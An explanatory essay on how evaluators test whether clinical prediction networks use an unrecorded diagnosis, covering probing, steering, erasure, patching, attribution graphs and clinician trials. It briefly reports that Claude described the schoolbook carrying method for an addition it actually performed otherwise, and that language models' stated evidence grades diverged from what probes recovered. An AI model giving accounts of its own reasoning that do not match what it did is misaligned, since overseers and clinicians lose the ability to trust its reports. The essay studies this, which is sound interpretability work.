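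### Why a recoverable diagnosis may be unused

The hidden state can hold information that the last step of a death predictor doesn't use. That step computes the log-odds of death as w · h + c, where h is the hidden state. The log-odds are 0 for a risk of 50% and −0.5 for the woman's 38%, and they change only when h moves along w. If h has 128 numbers, it can change in 127 independent directions without affecting the prediction, and a probe can read a disease from any of them.

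Some of the information in a hidden state may be left over from an earlier layer that needed it, and some may have come in with the data and never been removed. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied networks that detect 14 conditions on X-rays. An earlier study had frozen such a network and trained a new last layer to predict the patient's race. The new layer succeeded, and the study concluded from this that disease detectors risk using race.

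Glocker and colleagues repeated the test on networks that could not have learned about race from X-rays. Their 2021 preprint, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, reports AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for the disease detector, depending on the racial group. A network trained only on everyday photographs reached 0.77 to 0.79, and one with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. A network can therefore score well on this test without using race.

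The researchers then looked for signs that the model used race or sex to predict disease. They rebuilt the test set so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. In one dataset, this removed the differences in error rates for scans labelled "no finding", but Black patients still had different error rates for fluid around the lungs. They also trained a network to predict race, sex and disease together. It detected disease about as well as the original, which suggests that race and sex add little, although the result would be the same if the original network already had this information. Finally, they plotted the directions along which the hidden states varied most and found that race mostly did not line up with disease.

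Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but warned that their plots could miss weak relationships. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports a firmer connection between the demographic information in such networks and unequal performance between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes measuring whether unfairness rises and falls with how strongly networks encode an attribute.

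Glocker and colleagues examined whether two signals were correlated, but did not alter a hidden state in any of their tests. Two signals can be correlated even when the network does not use one of them.

### A network that ignores a perfect kidney signal

The toy network's hidden state again has two parts, severity s and a kidney signal k. This time each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6 because patients with kidney disease tend to be sicker. The predicted log-odds of death are 2s plus a constant. A patient has chronic kidney disease whenever k is above some cut-off, so a probe that reads k always identifies the disease correctly, even though raising k alone doesn't change the prediction.

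An evaluator who can't see this formula has to estimate which direction in the hidden state represents kidney disease. A common estimate is the average hidden state of patients with the disease minus the average of those without it. If the two groups differ by one unit in k, they differ by about 0.6 in s, so the difference points along (0.6, 1).

Moving the woman's hidden state one unit of k along that direction also raises s by 0.6. Her log-odds rise by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so her risk rises from 38% to 67%. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the network uses kidney disease.

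Comparing patients who are equally ill solves the problem in this example. The average difference is then (0, 1), and moving the hidden state along it does not change the prediction. In practice, the evaluator has to match patients on an outside measure of severity, such as a standard clinical score, and some difference in severity will remain.

Matching the two groups on the network's predicted risk would be a mistake. If the groups have the same average log-odds, their average last hidden states can't differ along w, so changing the hidden state by that difference won't change the prediction, whatever the disease. The test would show no dependence on kidney disease even in a network that relied heavily on it.

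### Adding a disease direction

Adding a direction to the hidden state, often called steering, takes only a few steps:

1. Choose a layer. Using training patients matched on age, sex, ward and severity, subtract the average hidden state of those without the disease from the average of those with it. Call the difference d.
2. Replace each test patient's hidden state h with h + αd, for several values of α between −2 and 2.
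3. Run the rest of the network and record how the log-odds change.
4. Repeat with random directions as long as d, and with directions for other diseases.

With α = 1, the step is as large as the average gap between real patients with and without the disease. A much larger step could produce an effect that never occurs in practice.

*TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful test of this kind. The researchers trained a network on 5.1 million diagnoses of people in UK Biobank by having it fill in masked entries in each person's history. For each target diagnosis, they chose 128 people who had it and 128 who didn't, matched on age, calendar year and length of history. They chose these people without looking at the feature's activity or the network's scores. They then masked one entry in each history, added or subtracted the direction of one sparse feature in the network's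 hidden state, and measured how the score for the target diagnosis changed.

*TRAIL-UKB* also warns that subtracting a standard amount of a feature is different from switching it off. If a patient's kidney signal is already low, the subtraction would push it below the level that means "no kidney disease". Because the network in *TRAIL-UKB* received diagnosis codes, its features can't show how a network represents withheld diagnoses, but the design would work equally well for a model that predicts death.

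### Erasing the disease

Erasure is the opposite test, checking whether the prediction gets worse once the disease can no longer be read from the hidden state. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT, a model that predicts missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it relied on from the hidden states, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the erased hidden states.

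Removing many directions harms the model regardless of what they represent, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's accuracy before any change was 94%.

| Property | Probe's accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after random removal | BERT's accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
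| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could recover where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, how well a probe recovered a property was unrelated to how much BERT's accuracy fell when that property was erased. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, erasing the boundaries did lower its accuracy by about one point. A property can therefore be slightly useful in one layer or task even if it is unused in another.

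Removing the 738 directions associated with grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82, because this version of BERT has 768 in total. Only the five-point difference is evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations in particular.

#### Erasure in one step

A later method avoids removing so many directions. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can detect a property, beyond guessing, exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of that property. It then finds the smallest change that makes the averages equal. For a single disease, the formula reduces to

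r(h) = h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Here d is the average difference between patients with and without the disease, μ is the average hidden state, and Σ describes how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. The formula removes one direction instead of hundreds. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a concept out of a model is the special case of this method in which the numbers in the hidden state are uncorrelated and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

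In the two-part example, s and k are correlated, and the formula turns (s, k) into (s − 0.6k, 0). The log-odds of death change from 2s to 2s − 1.2k. If the woman's k is 1, her predicted risk falls from 38% to 15%, although the network never used k.

The method is working as intended. Sicker patients are more likely to have kidney disease, so if the erasure removed only k, a linear classifier could still partly detect the disease from s. The erasure therefore has to change s too. A different linear method wouldn't help, because with only two numbers, any linear edit that hides the disease leaves only a multiple of s − 0.6k.

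*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines this conflict between an attribute and a correlated task, and discusses SPLINCE, a method that hides the attribute while preserving the covariance between the hidden state and the task label. In the two-part example, SPLINCE would preserve the hidden state's covariance with death, but the woman's prediction would still depend on s − 0.6k.

To check whether erasing a property also removed other information, Elazar and colleagues give the network the erased property as an extra input and retrain its last step. If accuracy doesn't recover, the erasure must have removed something else as well. Accuracy recovered almost fully for most properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations.

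An evaluator can't tell from recovered accuracy whether the erasure removed severity. If someone gives k back to the network in the two-part example, a retrained last step can compute 2(s − 0.6k) + 1.2k, which equals the original 2s, so accuracy returns in full despite the loss. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a network may make up for lost information in this way.

#### Erasing diagnoses from chest X-ray networks

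*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing withheld diagnoses. The researchers used 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients and looked up 20 diagnoses in the patients' hospital records, along with age, sex, race and body mass index. The networks received only the images. For each characteristic, the researchers subtracted the part of the hidden state that the characteristic linearly predicted, trained a new classifier for findings such as fluid on the lungs, and measured the fall in AUROC.

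| Characteristic | AUROC of a probe | Average fall in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to recover but made almost no difference to the findings. Heart failure was harder to recover but mattered most, as expected, because it enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up in and around the lungs. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding among the patients explained 51% of the variation in these falls, and how well a probe recovered the characteristic explained less than 1% more.

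The table shows how much useful information was lost with each removal, not what the networks had learned to use. The researchers trained a new classifier after each removal, so they did not test what an existing classifier had relied on. The six networks also ranked the characteristics almost identically, whether they had trained on X-rays or on ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues describe their measure as an association, and part of heart failure's effect may come from correlated signs of illness. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered AUROC by 0.026, about 44% less than the sum of the three separate falls.

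The linear erasure also left information that a small neural network could use to recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91. This doesn't matter if the next step is a weighted sum, but a network with several layers remaining could use information that a linear probe can't detect. The researchers repeated the test on five characteristics with a nonlinear form of erasure, and heart failure and age still mattered most.

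### Patching in a matched patient's state

Patching borrows a signal from a real patient instead of constructing one:

1. Pair a patient who has chronic kidney disease with one who doesn't, matched on age, sex, ward, severity and creatinine.
2. Run the network on both and save their hidden states.
3. Copy part of the first patient's hidden state into the second patient's.
4. Run the rest of the network and see how far the second patient's prediction moves towards the first patient's.
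5. Repeat with a donor who doesn't have the disease, to see how much any swap changes the prediction.

Copying the entire last hidden state would only make the network return the donor's prediction, so the evaluator has to copy something smaller, such as one sparse feature or the part of the state along the kidney direction.

The choice of direction matters here too. Suppose two patients have the same s and a predicted risk of 38%, but the donor's k is two units higher than the recipient's. Copying only k from the donor leaves the recipient's predicted risk at 38%. Copying the part of the state that lies along (0.6, 1) also raises the recipient's s by 0.88, which raises the predicted risk to 78%. Since both patients started at 38%, this result should make the evaluator suspect the direction.

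A patch can also produce exactly the right prediction through a pathway that the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2024, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, gives a small numerical example. In medical terms, suppose patient A has the hidden state (2, 0, 1) and patient B has (0, 0, 0). The output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B. The first number carries information about the disease but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is 0 for both patients.

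Suppose the evaluator now copies the part of A's state that lies along (1, 1, 0) into B. B's state becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, matching A's. This match wrongly suggests that the patch has found the mechanism. A's own output comes entirely from the third number, whereas the patch moved information from a number the output ignores into one that is normally inactive. The evaluator can detect this by changing each number separately and checking whether that number varies between real patients.

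*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) combines patching with a check against diagnosis codes. It examines a transformer trained on sequences of clinical events from MIMIC-IV. A language model interpreted the transformer's sparse features, some of which matched known clinical syndromes. The features' activity corresponded to disease categories based on held-out ICD codes. Patching had measurable downstream effects in source-target pairs, which the researchers used to trace how simpler features combine into features for syndromes.

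The study's abstract does not state whether diagnosis codes were among the model's inputs. "Held-out" might mean that the researchers kept the codes from the model, or only that they did not use them to name the features. If the codes were inputs, a feature that matches heart failure may be little more than a copy of the code for it. The abstract also gives no effect sizes. If a target is another feature, an effect on it shows that one internal signal affects another, but not that a forecast of death depends on the disease.

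### Predictions written down in advance

An evaluator who tests three layers, four step sizes and ten forecasts has 120 results to choose from. Before running the test, they should therefore write down the layer, direction and step size, which forecasts they expect to change, and by how much.

These predictions need to be specific to the disease. If a network represents chronic kidney disease, strengthening that signal should change its forecasts about the kidneys more than its other forecasts. A second hypothetical network predicts several outcomes, and the invented figures below show how much adding the kidney direction changes the log-odds of each one.

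| Forecast | If the direction stands for kidney disease | If it stands for general illness | Range for 95% of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis within two days | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| High potassium tomorrow | +0.7 | +0.5 | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| Ventilation within two days | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| Infection in the blood | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 to +0.2 |

In both cases, the kidney forecasts move far more than they would with a random direction. Only the other two forecasts reveal the difference.

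For the same reason, random directions are a weak control, as the two-part example shows. Suppose s and k are two of the 128 numbers in a hidden state, and the network doesn't use the other 126. A random direction as long as (0.6, 1) would change the log-odds by less than 0.4 about 95% of the time. The kidney direction changes them by 1.2, so it easily passes this control even though the network doesn't use k.

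Directions for other diseases provide a stricter comparison. If the network also carries a heart failure signal that has a correlation of 0.6 with severity, the heart failure direction will change the log-odds by 1.2 as well. Equal effects from the two disease directions would suggest that both carry severity. Before the test, the evaluator should decide whether to scale the directions to equal length or compare steps that match the real gap between patients.

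The network in the running example forecasts only death, so it has no kidney forecasts to compare, but its death forecasts still allow a specific test. If high creatinine is less dangerous in long-standing kidney disease than in sudden kidney failure, as in the earlier example, strengthening a signal for *chronic* kidney disease should lower the predicted risk for patients with high creatinine. Strengthening a general illness signal would raise the predicted risk for everyone.

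### States that no patient produces

Changing k while holding s fixed is the cleanest test in the two-part example, but it can create an unlikely patient. For example, a patient might have a mild illness (s = −1.5) and a weak kidney signal (k = −1). If the evaluator raises k to 2, the patient is still mildly ill but now has an extreme kidney signal. If the two parts follow a normal distribution, only about one patient in 2,000 would be as unusual.

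The formula 2s gives a sensible answer for any s and k, but a real network has learned only from the combinations in its training data. Its later layers may respond erratically to other combinations. A large change in the predicted risk might then mean only that the edit disrupted the network's computation.

Moving the hidden state along (0.6, 1) keeps it closer to those of real patients, but it changes severity as well as the kidney signal. No choice of direction removes this trade-off. The evaluator can take small steps, check that the effect grows smoothly, and measure how far each edited state lies from the nearest real ones. It would also help to exclude edited states that lie further from their nearest real neighbors than, say, 99% of real patients' states do, because an effect that appears only in those edits is not evidence of how the network handles real patients.

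### Spare copies of the signal

An intervention can also miss a disease that the network does use. Let the network have two copies of the kidney signal, k₁ and k₂, and let the log-odds be

2s + max(k₁, k₂)

If both copies equal 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the log-odds, because the other copy is enough to maintain them. Setting both to 0 lowers the log-odds by 1. An evaluator who tested the copies one at a time would conclude that the network ignores kidney disease.

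Copies of the disease information can also sit in different layers, and a network that still has access to creatinine can recompute the information after it has been erased. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply their erasure to every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. This makes it less likely that a copy remains, but each extra edit also removes a little more of whatever correlates with the disease. Random removals should cover the same layers, so that the number of edits is the same.

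Finding no effect is more convincing if the same procedure can detect a signal that the network is known to use. The evaluator could test this with the planted "condition Q", first in networks trained on data where the condition affects deaths, and then in networks trained on data where it doesn't.

### Suppressing note artefacts in a mortality model

Interventions can also be part of training. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (August 2026), Mu and Chen tried to stop mortality models from relying on quirks of hospital paperwork. Their models read the discharge notes of intensive-care patients and predicted who would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The notes contain diagnoses, so the models had this information.

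The researchers broke the models' hidden states into sparse features, and a language model labelled each feature three times. If all three labels called it an artefact of formatting or of removing patients' names, and unrelated to mortality, they subtracted it from the hidden state:

h̃ = h − Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here zⱼ is the activity of an artefact feature and dⱼ is its direction. The later layers were then trained on the altered states, so they could adapt to the change. The results therefore show how well a model can do without the artefacts, but they don't measure how much the original model relied on them.

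One comparison does suggest that what the features represent affects the predictions. Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of artefact features and mortality-related features. Blocking the artefact features improved the predictions, while blocking the mortality-related features made them worse.

Overall AUROC rose significantly in four of the eight main comparisons with ordinary training and fell in three. In the best case, it rose from 0.832 to 0.858. The area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to finding the few patients who died, did not improve significantly in any of the eight. All the runs used the same random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

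Mu and Chen tested the models under changed conditions by applying them, without further training, to 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III, an older database with different note templates. AUROC was higher than with ordinary training in eight of 12 comparisons and lower in four, and the differences ranged from −0.020 to +0.024. The predicted probabilities were usually better calibrated.

This was a mild test because both databases come from the same Boston hospital, and the researchers had used 120,000 MIMIC-III notes to find the features. They say it was not a test of distribution shift. A stronger test would use a hospital with its own templates, where the suppressed artefacts are no longer associated with the same outcomes.

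Mu and Chen also estimated how much each remaining feature contributed to the predictions. In 30 notes, the ranking from these estimates almost exactly matched the ranking from removing the features, with a correlation of 0.98. On average, a feature labelled "acute kidney failure" raised the log-odds of death by 0.02 when it was active, and one labelled "palliative care" raised them by 0.18.

Another feature raised them by 0.15. The paper's main results label it "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease. The appendix describes it more broadly, as worsening or new symptoms of any kind, and the example passage mentions fever, worsening pain and drainage. The prediction may well depend on this feature, but the lung disease label would give a clinician the wrong reason for the risk.

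## Whether using a diagnosis amounts to reasoning

If weakening the kidney signal in the woman's hidden state lowers her predicted risk from 38% to 20%, and the controls rule out a change in general severity, then the network uses the signal. Whether it also reasons with the concept of kidney disease depends on what "reasoning" means, and people who disagree about this often use the word differently.

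### Three meanings of "reasoning"

On a demanding view, a model reasons with a diagnosis if it draws the diagnosis from several findings, weighs it against rivals and reuses it for different questions. A doctor who concludes that the woman has chronic kidney disease can use that conclusion to choose a drug dose, anticipate high potassium and judge her risk of death. The best argument for this view is that a conclusion with so many uses is likely to hold up in new cases. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes such reuse in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it computes 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

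The main objection is that doctors often fall short of this standard. An experienced doctor may recognise shingles at a glance without considering anything else. The network in the running example cannot meet the standard either, because it was built to answer only one question. An evaluator could train a new last step to predict potassium from the same hidden state, but success would show only that the information is recoverable.

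On a modest view, a model reasons with a diagnosis if it has an internal variable that tracks the disease and drives the output. This view is useful because an evaluator can test it without deciding how closely a network has to resemble a doctor. But it is too broad, since the earlier toy formula would also qualify, and that formula only adds a kidney signal to a total, as a paper score sheet would.

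An intermediate view is possible. In an earlier example, a creatinine of 3 mg/dL carried a 40% risk of death without chronic kidney disease but 20% with it. Suppose that at lower creatinine values chronic disease raises the risk instead. Adding a fixed number of points for kidney disease cannot fit patients at both creatinine levels, so a network that predicts well for both has to let the disease signal change how creatinine affects its prediction. A network trained to predict death could pass that test, unlike a score sheet that only adds points.

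The third view is that all of this is association. The network learned which patterns accompany death, and calling one of them a diagnosis adds nothing. On this view, the network should be judged by whether its predictions stay accurate at other hospitals and in later years. A hospital does need to know this most, and it can measure accuracy without examining the network's internals.

But nobody can test every setting in advance. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case. She can't tell from a benchmark score of 95% whether to trust this particular answer. Nor can she check how the model did on similar cases, because which cases are similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify. She needs to know what in the model carries over from old cases to new ones. Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who tries to separate trustworthy pattern-matching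 from the untrustworthy kind ends up reinventing the concept of understanding. A sceptic could accept the distinction without using the word "understanding", but would then have given up the claim that only stability matters.

A model's instability can also mislead researchers about what it has learned. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a model trained on Manhattan taxi routes. The routes it produced implied impossible streets, and it did badly when researchers forced detours on it. The researchers concluded that it was far from recovering the street map. But Queloz, Beckmann and a colleague found an accurate map in the model's activations and traced its errors to the step that locates the taxi on that map.

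### The preeclampsia experiment

The best-documented medical case comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a short description of a patient who was 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom to ask her about.

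The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia".

The model could have reached this answer by two routes. It might have linked the words in the prompt directly to "visual disturbances", because they often occur together in medical text. Or it might have inferred preeclampsia and then recalled the disease's other signs. To distinguish the routes, the researchers built an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which on the way to the answer:

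1. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model that process information at each word. It had 30 million features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one.
2. They ran the original model on the prompt and kept its attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. They also added correction terms for whatever the transcoder got wrong. With these pieces fixed, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, the replacement can match the original's activations on that prompt exactly.
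3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed directly to each later one.
4. They removed weak contributions and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

In the graph, features for the patient's condition activated a group of preeclampsia features, some of which respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia" itself. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contributed much less. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for visual problems and protein in the urine. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were also active.

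The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for associated symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

### What the graph can miss

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may compute the answer differently from the original even when their activations match. The correction terms have no interpretation. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model moved information from one word to another. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter.

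*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies a more specific error in a small artificial model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoders rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps. This error would hide an intermediate diagnosis, so it can't easily account for the preeclampsia result. But it makes a graph that shows no disease poor evidence that the model skipped the diagnosis.

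The suppression experiment is therefore the stronger evidence. Šekrst and Geld point out that although the suppressed features belong to the transcoder, the changed answer comes from the original model. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, suppressing them would probably not have had the predicted effect.

### How the case fares on each view

The experiment satisfies the modest view. An internal signal for preeclampsia was present, and changing it changed the answer.

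On the demanding view, the result is mixed. The model combined several findings, although pregnancy dominated. It also activated a rival diagnosis, but that doesn't show that it weighed the two diagnoses against each other. Suppose the preeclampsia features add 3 points to "visual disturbances" and the gallbladder features add 2 to "decreased appetite". Suppressing the preeclampsia features would make "decreased appetite" the top-scoring answer, even though nothing in the model compared the two diseases. A better test would add a finding that favours the rival, such as gallstones on a scan, and check whether the preeclampsia features weaken.

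The researchers also did not test whether the model reuses the same features across different kinds of questions, because they asked only one kind. Those features ought to affect answers about treatment or the timing of delivery as well. In a geography example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's features for Texas with those for California, and its answer to a question about a state capital changed from Austin to Sacramento, but they describe no such swap between diseases.

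Their other medical prompts gave less clear results. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The swelling and breathlessness fed into features for heart failure, as they should. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, were also active, but the listed symptoms contributed only weakly to them. Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell the two conditions apart, but the researchers could not determine whether the model chose the question for that reason.

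One textbook case provides almost no evidence about stability. Lindsey and colleagues call it a proof of concept and warn against taking it as a reason to trust a model's medical answers without human experts.

Queloz and Beckmann read the case as a small but real instance of understanding. For them, a model understands what it is doing when its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal structure whose parts and connections roughly match those of the subject, and not by accident. That structure must be present, the case at hand must activate it correctly, and it must control the output. A claim that a model understands covers only the range of cases where these conditions hold. They think the preeclampsia result supports trusting the model only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

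A crude step in a model's method is also not enough reason to dismiss the model. Claude adds 36 and 59 with one pathway that estimates a total near 92 and another that works out that the last digit is 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95. A kidney signal that relies partly on rough cues could likewise be part of a reliable method. To judge whether a medical model's structure resembles the correct one, someone must first specify the correct structure, which is much harder for heart failure than for addition.

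### Why a language model is a different case

The prompt didn't include this patient's diagnosis, preeclampsia, but Claude's training text would have described the disease, its signs and its treatment many times. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* maps where five language models store knowledge of symptoms, diseases and drugs. One of them, Llama 3.3-70B, processes most of this knowledge in the first half of its layers.

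A network trained only on measurements and deaths may learn that a steadily high creatinine with anaemia carries a different risk from a sudden rise, but nothing in its training connects that pattern with a name, a treatment or other symptoms.

This also affects how researchers can check a label. Some of Claude's preeclampsia features respond to the word "preeclampsia", which helps confirm what they represent. No feature of a death predictor can respond to the words "chronic kidney disease", so researchers have to justify the label from patients' records. The Anthropic result therefore shows that a network can infer an unnamed disease and use it, but doesn't make it much more likely that a network trained without medical text does the same.

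### Taking a model's words as its reasoning

After answering, Claude explained that the patient's presentation suggested preeclampsia, which agreed with the result of the intervention. Claude's explanations don't always match how it reached an answer. When asked how it added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying, but it had used a different method.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) compared the two sources of information on a larger scale, using 20,611 medical claims, each graded high, moderate, low or very low for the strength of its supporting evidence. A linear probe recovered the grade from the hidden states of all 22 language models tested, with a median AUROC of 0.718. When asked to state the grade, the models were correct about 22% of the time, slightly worse than random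 guessing among the four grades, while the probe was correct 47% of the time.

That comparison makes the probe look better than it is, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had the grade "low", so answering "low" every time would have scored 48.5%. Rank correlations are fairer because a constant answer gets no credit. The median correlation with the true grades was 0.34 for the probe's scores and −0.03 for the models' stated grades.

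The hidden states seem to preserve the vocabulary of a claim, from which a probe can guess the grade. The study's other results give no sign that the models use this information as a measure of evidence, or that they know how strong the evidence is and fail to say so. A simple classifier based on the words and letter sequences in each claim reached an AUROC of 0.789, and adding the hidden states did not improve the result for any of the 22 models. A probe trained on two grading systems scored only 0.52 on a third. Steering the models along the grade direction changed their expressed certainty no more than steering along random directions did.

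A hospital can't assume that a model's stated reasons accurately describe its hidden state, or that a successful probe proves the model reasoned without saying so. If a language model writes "I considered chronic kidney disease because of the creatinine", the hospital still needs to test whether it did.

### Whether a useful explanation has to match the model

Critics of post-hoc explanations hold that an account which doesn't follow a model's process can't help anyone understand the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out this case before replying to it. Cynthia Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. Others call such explanations "fool's gold" because they reassure users without informing them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*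 (Oh, 2024) cites a proof that popular methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations often don't match the process behind their judgments either, and people rely on them anyway. They also cite a study in which highlighting the important parts of chest X-rays improved the accuracy of radiologists working with AI by 4.7 percentage points at finding lung lesions. Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. An approximate explanation can suggest a hypothesis about a disease, which researchers can test by other means.

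Much of this dispute depends on what the explanation is for. If it names kidney disease for a man with no kidney code, it may prompt a useful blood test even if the death predictor never distinguished the disease. But in that case the disease doesn't explain his predicted risk. If the test ruled out kidney disease, his doctor would expect the predicted risk to change, but it need not change if the network never used the disease. Hatherley and colleagues concede a version of this point. A manager who blames the budget for rejecting a proposal but really fears losing influence would still reject it if money became available.

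There is also no single agreed way to measure how well an explanation matches the model's computation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses eight criteria. Some test how the model's score changes after deleting words or replacing inputs with neutral values, and another tests how it changes after restoring pixels to a blurred image. Such criteria suit explanations made of inputs, but a diagnosis withheld from the model is not an input.

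### When clinicians saw what a biased model was looking at

Even an explanation that accurately exposes a fault may not help. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a trial published in 2023 by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the model.

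Some of the models were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, outside the lungs. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the main results:

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with about 73% unaided |
|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
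| Reasonably accurate model, with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points, and explanations did not repair the loss |

Clinicians still followed the advice when the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the body. A list of diseases could be harder to challenge, since "heart failure" seems a more plausible reason for a high risk of death than a highlighted collarbone does for pneumonia. But the trial didn't test disease names, and its written cases didn't give clinicians the time and information they would have on a ward.

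Other studies found little effect of any kind. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain could be due to chance. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to whether the explanations had influenced them, so a hospital shouldn't judge an explainer by asking its doctors how useful they find it.

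### What each level of evidence permits a hospital to write

Readers are unlikely to correct an overstated explanation, so its wording must reflect the limits of the evidence. The hospital could use these sentences for the woman's kidney disease. Each row assumes that the rows above it also hold.

| What the hospital has established | What it can write |
|---|---|
| The disease is in her record | "The explanation matches her record for chronic kidney disease." |
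| The explanations beat a matched permutation | "Across patients, the explanations match recorded kidney disease more often than age, sex and ward would predict." |
| A probe beats its baselines in new patients | "Chronic kidney disease is recoverable from the model's hidden state." |
| Changing the signal changes the prediction more than the control changes do | "The prediction uses an internal signal associated with chronic kidney disease." |
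| The effect is specific to the disease and persists where doctors test and prescribe differently | "The prediction uses an internal signal for chronic kidney disease." |
| The signal draws on several findings, responds to evidence for rival diagnoses and serves more than one question | "In cases like those tested, the model reasons with chronic kidney disease." |

Someone who holds the modest view would accept "reasons with" in the fifth row, so a hospital that uses the phrase should state which meaning it intends. Under the demanding meaning, a network that predicts only death can't qualify for the last row.

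The word "because" needs similar care in a sentence like "Her risk is high because of chronic kidney disease". This is a claim about one patient, and the model's signal for the disease can raise the predicted risk for some patients and lower it for others. Before writing the sentence, the hospital has to change that signal in her own hidden state and see her predicted risk fall. Even then, it should write "her predicted risk", because the test concerns the model and not what is making her ill.
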